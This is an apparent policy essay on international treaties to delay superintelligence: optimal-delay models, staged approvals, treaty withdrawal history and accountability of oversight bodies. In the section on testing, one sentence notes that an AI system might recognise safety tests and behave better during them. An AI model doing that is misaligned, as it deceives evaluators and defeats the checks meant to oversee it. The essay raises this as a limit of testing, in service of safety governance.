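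Carlsmith sets b at 0.1% a year for the survival of civilisation, which corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of some other existential catastrophe in a century. He uses 0.75% for individuals, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Both values assume that safe superintelligence would remove the danger completely, an assumption that favours going ahead.

Suppose that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Checking the test once a year gives these results:

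| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Counting individual deaths (b = 0.75%) | Counting only civilisation's survival (b = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait 10 years, go ahead at 7.0% risk | Wait 29 years, go ahead at 0.9% |
| 25% | Wait 7 years, go ahead at 2.7% | Wait 14 years, go ahead at 0.4% |
| 50% | Wait 4 years, go ahead at 1.3% | Wait 7 years, go ahead at 0.2% |

The acceptable risk depends on how fast safety research is progressing. A treaty that required the risk to fall below 1% would be about right in some of these cases but would add nearly two decades of delay in another. This is why Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

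The test can also produce strange results. If safety research stopped making any progress, waiting would not make development safer, so under the test, going ahead at once would be the better choice even with a 20% risk. That follows only if humanity is certain to build superintelligence eventually. Otherwise, the comparison would also have to include never building it.

The value of b also excludes dangers created by the limits themselves. If enforcing them added a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophic war, b would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the wait in the middle row would fall from 14 years to 8. Carlsmith notes that b could change for other reasons too. Existing AI may make engineered pandemics more likely, but it may also help prevent them. He concludes that a well-run delay of at least a few years, and perhaps a good deal longer, would probably be worth it.

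### Bostrom's case for short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, argues in a working paper that people alive today should usually want only a short delay (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because without it everyone alive today will eventually die anyway.

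He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. If waiting is possible, the best delay in his simplest model is:

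t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5%. With a 20% initial risk and a quarter of the remaining risk removed each year, the formula gives an optimal delay of 3.3 years before launch. With a 5% initial risk, the optimal delay is zero.

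Carlsmith thinks an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, and Bostrom's figures support him. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or slightly under 0.8% of the population. A 2.5% rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Using 0.75% instead raises the best delay from 3.3 to 7.5 years, or from zero to 2.7 years if the initial risk is 5%. The lower rate suits a delay of a few years better, but it would be too low over several decades because the people alive now will age.

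In Bostrom's more complicated models, valuing distant years less usually favors longer delays, while a large improvement in the quality of life favors shorter ones. He thinks safety research would progress fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deployed it widely, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and pausing there for months or a few years.

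The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, as he acknowledges. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that it is reckless to leave their interests to later work when policymakers might act on the paper now. He adds that most people would not accept a large chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that Bostrom never asks whether they consent. Carlsmith argues that if Bostrom were right about what serves people's interests, they should already be organising their lives around surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone does.

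*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a case for giving the distant future less weight. It argues that people are right to refuse devastating harm over the coming decades in exchange for benefits over the next billion years, because nobody can predict so far ahead. This is a good reason to distrust calculations about trillions of future lives, but it is less persuasive as an argument against avoiding extinction this century, because extinction would also deprive today's children of most of their lives.

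Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret development, a military exemption and a bureaucracy that adds paperwork without reducing risk. One of his worries is that the people who decide when to proceed may always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting another few decades suits them. After those decades, others like them will have taken over and will have their own reasons to wait. A standing international body with broad discretion could therefore postpone superintelligence forever without deciding to ban it.

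### A halt or a series of steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a treaty of unlimited duration. They doubt that today's researchers can make superintelligence safe, so they would use the time to develop ways of making people more intelligent and let those people try. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade if it depends on changing biological brains. A halt also spares officials from deciding which experiments are safe enough. If further safety research on current AI would mostly make AI more capable, there may be no safe experiments to approve.

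Carlsmith would have developers advance in stages and meet safety standards again at each one. He thinks the idea of a single pause is misleading because it suggests that researchers solve the problem once and then return to racing. Regulators could also change the standards if the limits were failing. For example, if a secret project were catching up, they might accept more risk in an approved project so that it stayed ahead.

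Approving each step requires a standard. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company to a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Over a year, that would still allow an 11% risk from one company, or a combined risk of about 30% from three companies if their risks were independent.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a ceiling close to this one. In its scenario, a leading developer would normally take 18 months to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival could catch up in about a year, so development must finish within 30 months. To stay under the ceiling, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final system 57-fold. This would take about 17 months if the developer put all its computation into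 safety. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the developer would have to break the ceiling or miss the deadline.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario's figures come from forecasters' judgments. The one-year window is also an assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model, finds that a leader can pause alone for about a year, but this doesn't independently confirm the window because the model also assumes that a rival would take 12 months to catch up.

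Gan distinguishes the danger of using a powerful system, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one, which grows with each advance. A halt removes only the second danger, so it is safest early, while existing systems are still fairly harmless. But Bostrom may be right that researchers learn most later, when they have the dangerous system to study. Splitting development into smaller steps gives regulators more chances to stop, although it does not reduce the total advance.

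Those chances are of little use if the tests are poor. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Suppose regulators think a system is equally likely to carry a 20% risk or a 5% risk, and it then passes five tests in a row. A system with a 20% risk would do that 33% of the time and one with a 5% risk 77% of the time, so there is still a 30% chance that they have the more dangerous one. Even this assumes that the system does not recognise the tests and behave better during them.

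With tests this weak, an initial halt seems the safer choice, and Carlsmith accepts that one might be worth it even without a plan for later approvals. But a treaty could include such a plan from the start. Members could set a date for the first review and, until then, lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. At each review they could vote on raising the threshold by a small, fixed amount, with the new level lapsing if later tests went badly. To prevent the endless postponement that Bostrom fears, the treaty could gradually reduce the majority needed to loosen the limits, perhaps from thirteen members of a fifteen-member council at the first review to ten at the third. Governments that wanted to keep the limits would then have to continue persuading others that the danger remained, and a government that wanted to loosen them would have a reason to stay in the treaty until the next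 vote.

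## Keeping countries in the agreement for decades

Suppose five countries are each essential to an AI agreement because they lead in AI or make the chips it depends on, and each has an independent 3% chance of leaving in any year. The probability that all five stay for five years is 0.97^25, or about 47%. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades, and the probability that all five stay for twenty years is about 5%.

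| Each country's yearly chance of leaving | Five essential countries, after 5 years | Five essential countries, after 20 years | Two essential countries, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47% | 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 61% | 82% |

Countries don't really leave agreements independently. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because all five feared Russia. In this calculation, shared causes improve the agreement's chance of lasting. If the agreement's five essential countries always left together or not at all, it would face one 3% risk a year instead of five, and would have a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. Imitation is more harmful, because if one exit makes others more likely, an agreement that could have survived losing a single member may lose several.

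The calculation also treats the yearly risk as known and constant. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 3% or 0.5%. If all five countries are still members after ten years, the probability that it is 0.5% rises to 78%. An agreement that survives its first decade would then have better prospects than it started with, unless the temptation to leave has grown. With AI, that temptation may well grow as algorithms improve.

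### How countries have left

An AI company can drop a pledge immediately, but a country usually has to give notice before leaving a treaty. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of the agreements in her sample let members withdraw and 19% let them temporarily set aside a duty. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had neither kind of clause nor an end date. Four arms treaties give some idea of how these clauses work when a treaty is under strain.

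| Treaty | Term and notice | How it ended or lost a member |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, signed 1922 | Until at least 31 December 1936; two years' notice | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995; three months' notice | North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and announced its exit in 2003 |
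| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed 1972 | No end date; six months' notice | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| New START, in force 2011 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five; three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

The naval treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It did not require a country to justify leaving, and Japan's formal notice gave no reason (reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). Japan's ambassador explained separately that his government wanted to end the ratio system (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Under that system, Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States had. The American secretary of state expressed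 regret but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty" (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

The Washington Naval Treaty required a conference within a year of any notice of withdrawal. The conference opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the next month. The two-year notice period gave both Japan and the other navies time to plan. Japan's designers had already started on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's weight limit, and a shipyard began building it in November 1937. Two years' warning was useful because battleships took years to build, whereas a country leaving an AI agreement could have its chips running within days.

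The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. A country could leave only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it judged for itself whether they had. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, saying that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. The withdrawal clause required him only to give his reasons and wait six months. Russia called the decision a mistake, and on the day after the American exit it abandoned START II, a separate agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

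North Korea used the same formula to escape inspectors. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, weeks after the IAEA demanded access, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many governments have never accepted that it left, but it still tested a bomb in 2006. By Finke's count, no other member has used the withdrawal clause. An AI treaty could close this loophole by making any suspended notice lapse, so that a country would have to restart the full notice period.

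New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia never withdrew from the treaty, but in February 2023 it announced a suspension, which the treaty did not provide for, and stopped sharing data. It promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until 2026, and the United States announced it was ready to do the same, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits after the treaty ended. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired without an American reply. A week later, Russia said it would still respect the limits if the United States did (Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*).

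For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. A promise to stay within the old limits is better than nothing, but it is a poor substitute for inspections. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. After that, they needed a new agreement to keep the same limits in force, and by 2026 they were barely talking.

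### How much warning to require

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental. They found that longer notice periods tend to go with enforcement problems, in which each member would gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's later finding that treaties tend to have longer waiting periods, during which nobody may leave, where governments worry that they will later be tempted to back out. An AI agreement would have both problems, so on this pattern it should have a waiting period followed by a long notice period.

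Long notice periods for withdrawal don't seem to deter countries from joining an agreement. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, though such agreements were rare. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before, so negotiators have reason to reuse old wording. But signing an environmental treaty often requires little of a government. A country that expects to overtake its rivals in AI has more to lose by accepting limits, and it will probably demand an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits.

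The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how much the length and timing of withdrawal periods can matter. Members could not give notice in the first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined 107 days later under his successor. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, at the start of his new term. The three-year restriction had long since expired, so the United States left a year later, with no presidential election in between.

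The United States elects a president every four years. If it gave notice of withdrawal at a random time, the chance of an election falling within the notice period would be 8% for a four-month period, 25% for one year and 50% for two years. A president who gives notice on the first day in office can complete the withdrawal before the next election unless the notice period is almost four years or longer.

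Finke nevertheless recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, less than most of the treaties that Koremenos and Nau studied. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house them. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take a year. If the notice period were longer, a member might still be bound by the agreement when the outsider caught up.

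That is a real danger, but short notice also gives members less warning when one of them leaves. A departing member, unlike Finke's outsider, already has its data centres. The treaty could treat the two cases differently. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was catching up, the members could change the limits together within weeks. A country that wanted to leave on its own would have to give two years' notice and admit inspectors throughout. Members would need a workable voting rule for changing the limits, or they would leave instead.

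Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier. He cites the relative success of the naval treaty, but that treaty had an exit clause, and Japan used it. The treaty's record is better support for a long minimum term. Under international law, the presumption is that members cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. That presumption has limited force. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations, whose Charter has no exit clause, and stayed away until the following year.

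Negotiators could also make some obligations continue after a country withdraws. Helfer notes that investment treaties often protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a country leaves. A similar clause in an AI agreement could keep chips bought and models trained under the agreement open to inspection for a decade after the owner's country had left. A determined government would ignore the clause, but chip makers in other countries would then have clear legal grounds for refusing to supply that government.

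### Making membership worth keeping

A country has less to lose by leaving an agreement if it expects the agreement to end soon anyway. Suppose membership is worth 1 unit a year to a country, and leaving would bring a one-time gain of 20. If each of the four other essential members has a 3% chance of leaving each year, the agreement would last about nine more years on average, so the country gains more by leaving now. If each has a 0.5% chance, the agreement would last about fifty years on average, and the country gains more by staying. Expectations about how long an agreement will last are therefore partly self-fulfilling.

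Scher and colleagues propose offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Benefits like these have influenced nuclear decisions. South Korea gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after the United States made clear that help with its reactors, and perhaps the alliance itself, was at stake. North Korea accepted a freeze on its plutonium programme in 1994 in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The reactors were years late when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium in 2002. The oil shipments stopped, and within weeks North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withholding a benefit may be the right punishment for cheating, but it also leaves the country with less to lose by quitting the agreement.

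The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the most successful case of paying countries to take part. Members agreed to create it in 1990, and richer members top it up every three years. It pays developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Seven richer and seven developing countries run it, and a decision needs a majority of each group. China and India had refused to join the protocol without such help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Finke finds that no country has ever left the protocol.

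The fund did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every member had agreed to stop making, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. A fund also gives its donors a reason to leave. The United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries with climate change, and had paid $1 billion when Trump cited the cost as one of his reasons for leaving the Paris Agreement. An AI fund could attract countries with few chips of their own, but no plausible sum would keep the United States or China in the agreement. The agreement can instead offer each of them proof that the other is holding back.

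Domestic law can slow a country's withdrawal from an agreement. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Helfer describes how a South African court ruled the notice invalid because Parliament had not approved it. The government revoked the notice in March 2017, and South Africa is still a member. Britain's Supreme Court likewise ruled in January 2017 that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union, but Parliament gave it within two months. A requirement for parliamentary approval works best when the legislature disagrees with the government or has other priorities.

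American presidents have met less resistance when withdrawing from treaties. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued over Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed Congress's approval. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty. The treaty could also require any withdrawal notice to include proof that the country's legislature had approved it. Otherwise, according to Helfer's sources, other governments will normally take a foreign minister's word that he has the authority to withdraw.

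Broad support at the start does not guarantee that a treaty will last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties made with overwhelming consensus have often proved fragile, while those that governments fought over have lasted better. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 to 15, and the United States later left the ABM Treaty but stayed in the other. Two treaties prove very little, but a hard fight makes supporters organise, and they may still be organised when someone proposes to leave.

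Companies that profit from the rules can provide some of that organisation. During his first term, Trump did not send the Senate an ozone treaty amendment that limits HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. But American manufacturers had substitutes to sell and lobbied for domestic limits, which he signed into law in December 2020. He left the Paris Agreement even though Apple, Google and even ExxonMobil had urged him to stay. The refrigerant makers may have succeeded because they stood to gain directly from the rule, while most of the companies that supported Paris merely preferred it.

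An AI agreement would create some businesses that benefit from the limits, such as auditors, makers of tamper-proof chips and companies licensed to run existing models. They would be small compared with the developers that want the limits lifted. They could also later oppose loosening the limits even if safety research had justified it.

An international body needs secure funding because a member that pays a large share of its budget can weaken it without leaving, and can cripple it by leaving. After the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization and stopped paying, the organisation planned to cut more than a fifth of its jobs. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills are less exposed to this risk. Since 1978 they have collected money directly from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, so governments can't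 withhold it. The funds still depend on governments to report who received the oil, and some fail to do so. An AI body could collect a levy from the few companies that make advanced chips, although tighter limits on AI would reduce the revenue, as they would for a national levy on training.

### What decay looks like before anyone leaves

A country's commitment often weakens years before it gives notice, and some agreements stop working without losing a member.

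| Sign | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid dues | The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 | It lost its vote in 2013, left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026 |
| Lapsed inspections | New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
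| Late reports | By September 2025, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had filed plans due that February | Most had filed by the end of the year |
| Vacant posts | From 2017 the United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body | It could hear no new appeals after December 2019, though no country had left |
| Widening exemptions | Japan's "scientific" whaling programme in the Antarctic raised its yearly target from about 300 minke whales to about 850 | An international court ruled against the programme in 2014, and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 |

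Late reports are the weakest of these signs. About half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have typically failed to file their yearly declarations, but none has left. A large exemption can be a way of easing a country into the rules, so exemptions need to be tracked over time. When the ozone treaty banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide in richer countries in 2005, American farmers got exemptions for more than a third of their former use. Those exemptions shrank almost to nothing over the next dozen years, whereas Japan's whaling programme grew.

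Even a good warning sign will produce many false alarms, because exits are rare. Suppose 3% of members leave in a given year, and that 80% of the members that left were already behind on their dues, compared with 10% of those that stayed. A country behind on its dues then has about a 20% chance of leaving. That is nearly seven times the average and justifies a visit from the Director-General, but about four out of five such countries will stay.

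Automatic penalties may do harm. UNESCO's rules took away the American vote after two years of arrears, which gave the country less reason to stay. It is safer to design the agreement so that neglect does not weaken it. Officials could stay in post until members agreed on successors, which would have kept the World Trade Organization's appeal judges working. Inspectors could treat any data centre with an overdue report as undeclared. Exemptions could expire each year unless the council renewed them, and the body could publish the share of large training runs that were exempt. If that share rose from 5% to 40%, the agreement might no longer limit very much, even if every country were still a member.

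## Holding the bodies to account

A government can leave an international body it dislikes, but a company that can't get a licence or a citizen who thinks the limits are too loose doesn't have that option. Both need someone who can make officials explain a decision and change it if the explanation is poor.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they have not. Accountability operates after the fact, whereas checks and balances work beforehand by requiring a second person's consent. An AI authority would need both. It may not be able to undo a mistaken approval, so a second person should have to consent to each one. Most refusals need a good appeals process instead, because the authority can correct a mistaken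 refusal later.

Political theorists disagree about who has the right to hold such a body to account. Grant and Keohane describe a delegation model, in which the right belongs to those who gave the body its powers, and a participation model, in which it belongs to those affected by the body's decisions. An AI body set up by the United States and China would answer to two governments under the first model and to nearly everyone under the second. Grant and Keohane argue that organisations like the World Bank are already more tightly controlled than powerful states are, but that those states exercise most of that control.

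They list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The last column applies them to a body that handles secrets about AI.

| Mechanism | Who holds the body to account | Does it work with secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials, over their staff | Yes, but they can also punish honest inspectors |
| Supervisory | Member governments | Yes, for governments that may see the files |
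| Fiscal | Whoever pays | Yes, but a funder can punish a correct finding |
| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Only if judges can see the evidence |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Hardly, since a regulator sells nothing |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Partly, if foreign regulators have clearance |
| Public reputation | Other organisations and the public | Weakly, until officials release the evidence |

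Public pressure works best when outsiders can check the facts. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. No outside group could check a claim about a classified training run in the same way. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* links power, institutional design and public attention to the kinds of accountability an organisation can deliver. An AI body would attract plenty of attention but could disclose little to the public.

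That leaves courts to do much of the work of holding the bodies to account. Courts also have to respond to a complaint from a single company or person without political backing. Three disputes from other fields show how far courts can help.

### A limit that an American court would not enforce

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned American exemptions from the Montreal Protocol's ban on the pesticide methyl bromide. The protocol allowed exemptions only for "critical uses" that its members agreed on. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly made or imported and the rest had to come from stocks. They also said that countries should permit new production only where existing stocks were insufficient, and only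 after taking every feasible step to reduce use.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without first deducting the whole stockpile, and it let farmers with less critical needs draw on the stockpile too. It refused to disclose the stockpile's size during a lawsuit over whether that information was confidential. The evidence suggested the stockpile was at least as large as the year's exemption.

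The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and first had to show that the rule would injure its own members. Its expert predicted that the extra ozone loss would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The judges initially dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any one member was trivial. They changed their minds after seeing lifetime risks of between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000, which implied two to four cancers among the group's nearly half a million members.

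NRDC then lost on the main question. Congress had told the EPA to grant exemptions only as far as the protocol allowed, but the court held that the members' later decisions were not "law" that American judges could enforce. Otherwise, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or let other countries amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, under which the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they reasoned, would think that the agreement had changed American law. The court concluded that the members meant such decisions to be enforceable "as a political matter at the negotiating table".

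A lawyer who had served on the American delegation objected in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that nobody at the talks had suggested the decisions had no legal force. They might bind the United States under international law even if its own courts could not apply them, in which case other governments could complain but American citizens could not. One judge also left open whether an international court's judgment would carry more weight. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that one such judgment did not bind American courts without an act of Congress.

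The ruling matters for any AI treaty that lets a council change a compute threshold. Congress had defined the Montreal Protocol to include future "adjustments", the formal changes to its schedules, but both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. An AI statute could likewise provide for future changes by banning training above 10^24 FLOP and directing the national authority to adopt any lower figure the council set, down to 10^22, unless Congress passed a law to stop it. This would be safer than relying on a side agreement, but the court did not decide how much lawmaking Congress may delegate abroad, and a developer would surely raise that question in a challenge to the statute.

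The legislature should itself decide what is illegal, how far the threshold may move, the maximum penalties and who may search private premises. It can leave the exact threshold, the choice of tests and the list of approved techniques to specialists, because these details need revising often.

The case also exposed an imbalance in who can sue. A developer can easily show that a limit harms it, but someone who thinks the limit is too loose has to prove a personal injury. A small chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone is harder to present as a personal injury than skin cancer is. Legislators could authorise state attorneys general to sue, although federal judges would still ask what injury their states had suffered.

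### The freeze on Yassin Kadi's money

On 19 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member had to freeze his money. The European Union did so through its own regulation, which also covered Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. Both sued, saying nobody had given them a chance to defend themselves. In 2005 a lower European court ruled that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because the UN Charter took precedence over European law.

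The EU's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2008, almost seven years after the listing. The European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 60/08* (2008) explains that judges could review the European regulation without questioning the Security Council resolution behind it. They accepted that officials need not warn people before freezing their money, since the owners would move it. But officials had to give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and the EU had never told Kadi or Al Barakaat the evidence against them. The court annulled the freeze on both but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure, and noted that the measures might still prove justified.

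The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept his money frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN took him off its list in October 2012, and the EU lost its final appeal in 2013.

The European judges had no authority over the Security Council, but every government now had reason to worry that courts would stop applying UN sanctions, and in December 2009 the council created an ombudsperson to examine people's requests to be removed from this list. The ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the person and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. A single government can therefore no longer keep a name on the list by withholding its consent.

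By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 requests through this procedure and granted 71 of them, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). This 70% success rate doesn't measure how many of the original listings were wrong, because the ombudsperson considers whether there are grounds for a listing now, and people with strong cases are more likely to apply. Still, before the office existed, many of those people would have had little hope of getting off the list.

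The ombudsperson had 22 standing arrangements with governments for seeing classified information. Since June 2024 petitioners have been entitled to the full report, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out, instead of a summary. However, the office can't force a government to cooperate. In the two cases it finished between March and September 2024, which took 13 and 14 months, seven governments never replied. The ombudsperson also complained that his office still lacked full autonomy within the UN, and that the UN's shortage of cash was disrupting his trips to interview petitioners. People on other UN sanctions lists can't use the office.

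An AI body will sometimes have to act before it explains, for example by cutting power to a suspected illegal training run before the operator can copy the model. The European judges would probably accept that, but they would object if the operator still had no explanation months later.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members unanimously reappointed him for a second term, due to end in May 2005.

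On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. The United States accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war. American officials denied this.

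In March the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. It got 17 votes, 11 short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then asked for a special meeting of all the members, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the motion passed even though fewer than half of the countries taking part had voted for it.

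Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal did not rule on his allegation that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The judges disagreed in *Judgment No. 2232*, published in July 2003, holding that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative act even if the motives were political. They called the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They wrote that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head and that members may not end it whenever they like. Dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, they added, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent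 and impartial body.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his remaining salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for a year. He therefore stayed out of office, as the United States had wanted, and the OPCW paid the award. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, considers whether the tribunal had in effect reviewed a decision by the organisation's highest political organ, since a director-general is more than an ordinary employee.

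Grant and Keohane's account of delegation helps explain the disagreement. An agent is supposed to do what the people who appointed him want, whereas a trustee, such as a judge, is supposed to perform the duties of an office even when that displeases them. The United States treated Bustani as an agent who had lost the confidence of the governments he worked for, while the tribunal treated him more like a trustee. The head of an inspectorate has to be a trustee because the governments that appoint him are also the governments he inspects.

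The MIRI draft's consensus rule would stop the United States from repeating this manoeuvre alone, but it would also let either power block the removal of a Director-General who favoured it. A better procedure would require written charges, then a ruling by independent judges on whether the charges were true, and then a two-thirds vote. The judges would need to rule within about a month, while the Director-General was suspended on full pay and a deputy ran the office. Limiting the Director-General to a single long term would also help, because an official hoping for a second term has a reason to please the largest members.

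### Who could overrule each decision

The three disputes suggest that each of a restraint regime's main powers should have a different reviewer. The table gives one possible arrangement. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes and the 24-hour deadline for opening a site come from the MIRI draft, and the other time limits are examples.

| Power | Who can demand reasons | Who can overturn the decision | How quickly |
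|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | Member governments and their legislatures | The council; within a country, a court if the limit exceeds what the statute allows | Emergency changes lapse after thirty days without the council's approval |
| Refuse a licence | The applicant | A tribunal whose judges can see secret evidence | 60 days |
| Inspect a site | The owner and its government | A judge, who can narrow the search or exclude an inspector | Within the 24 hours before the site must open |
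| Impose a sanction | The accused company or government | Independent judges | First hearing within a week, full ruling within 90 days |

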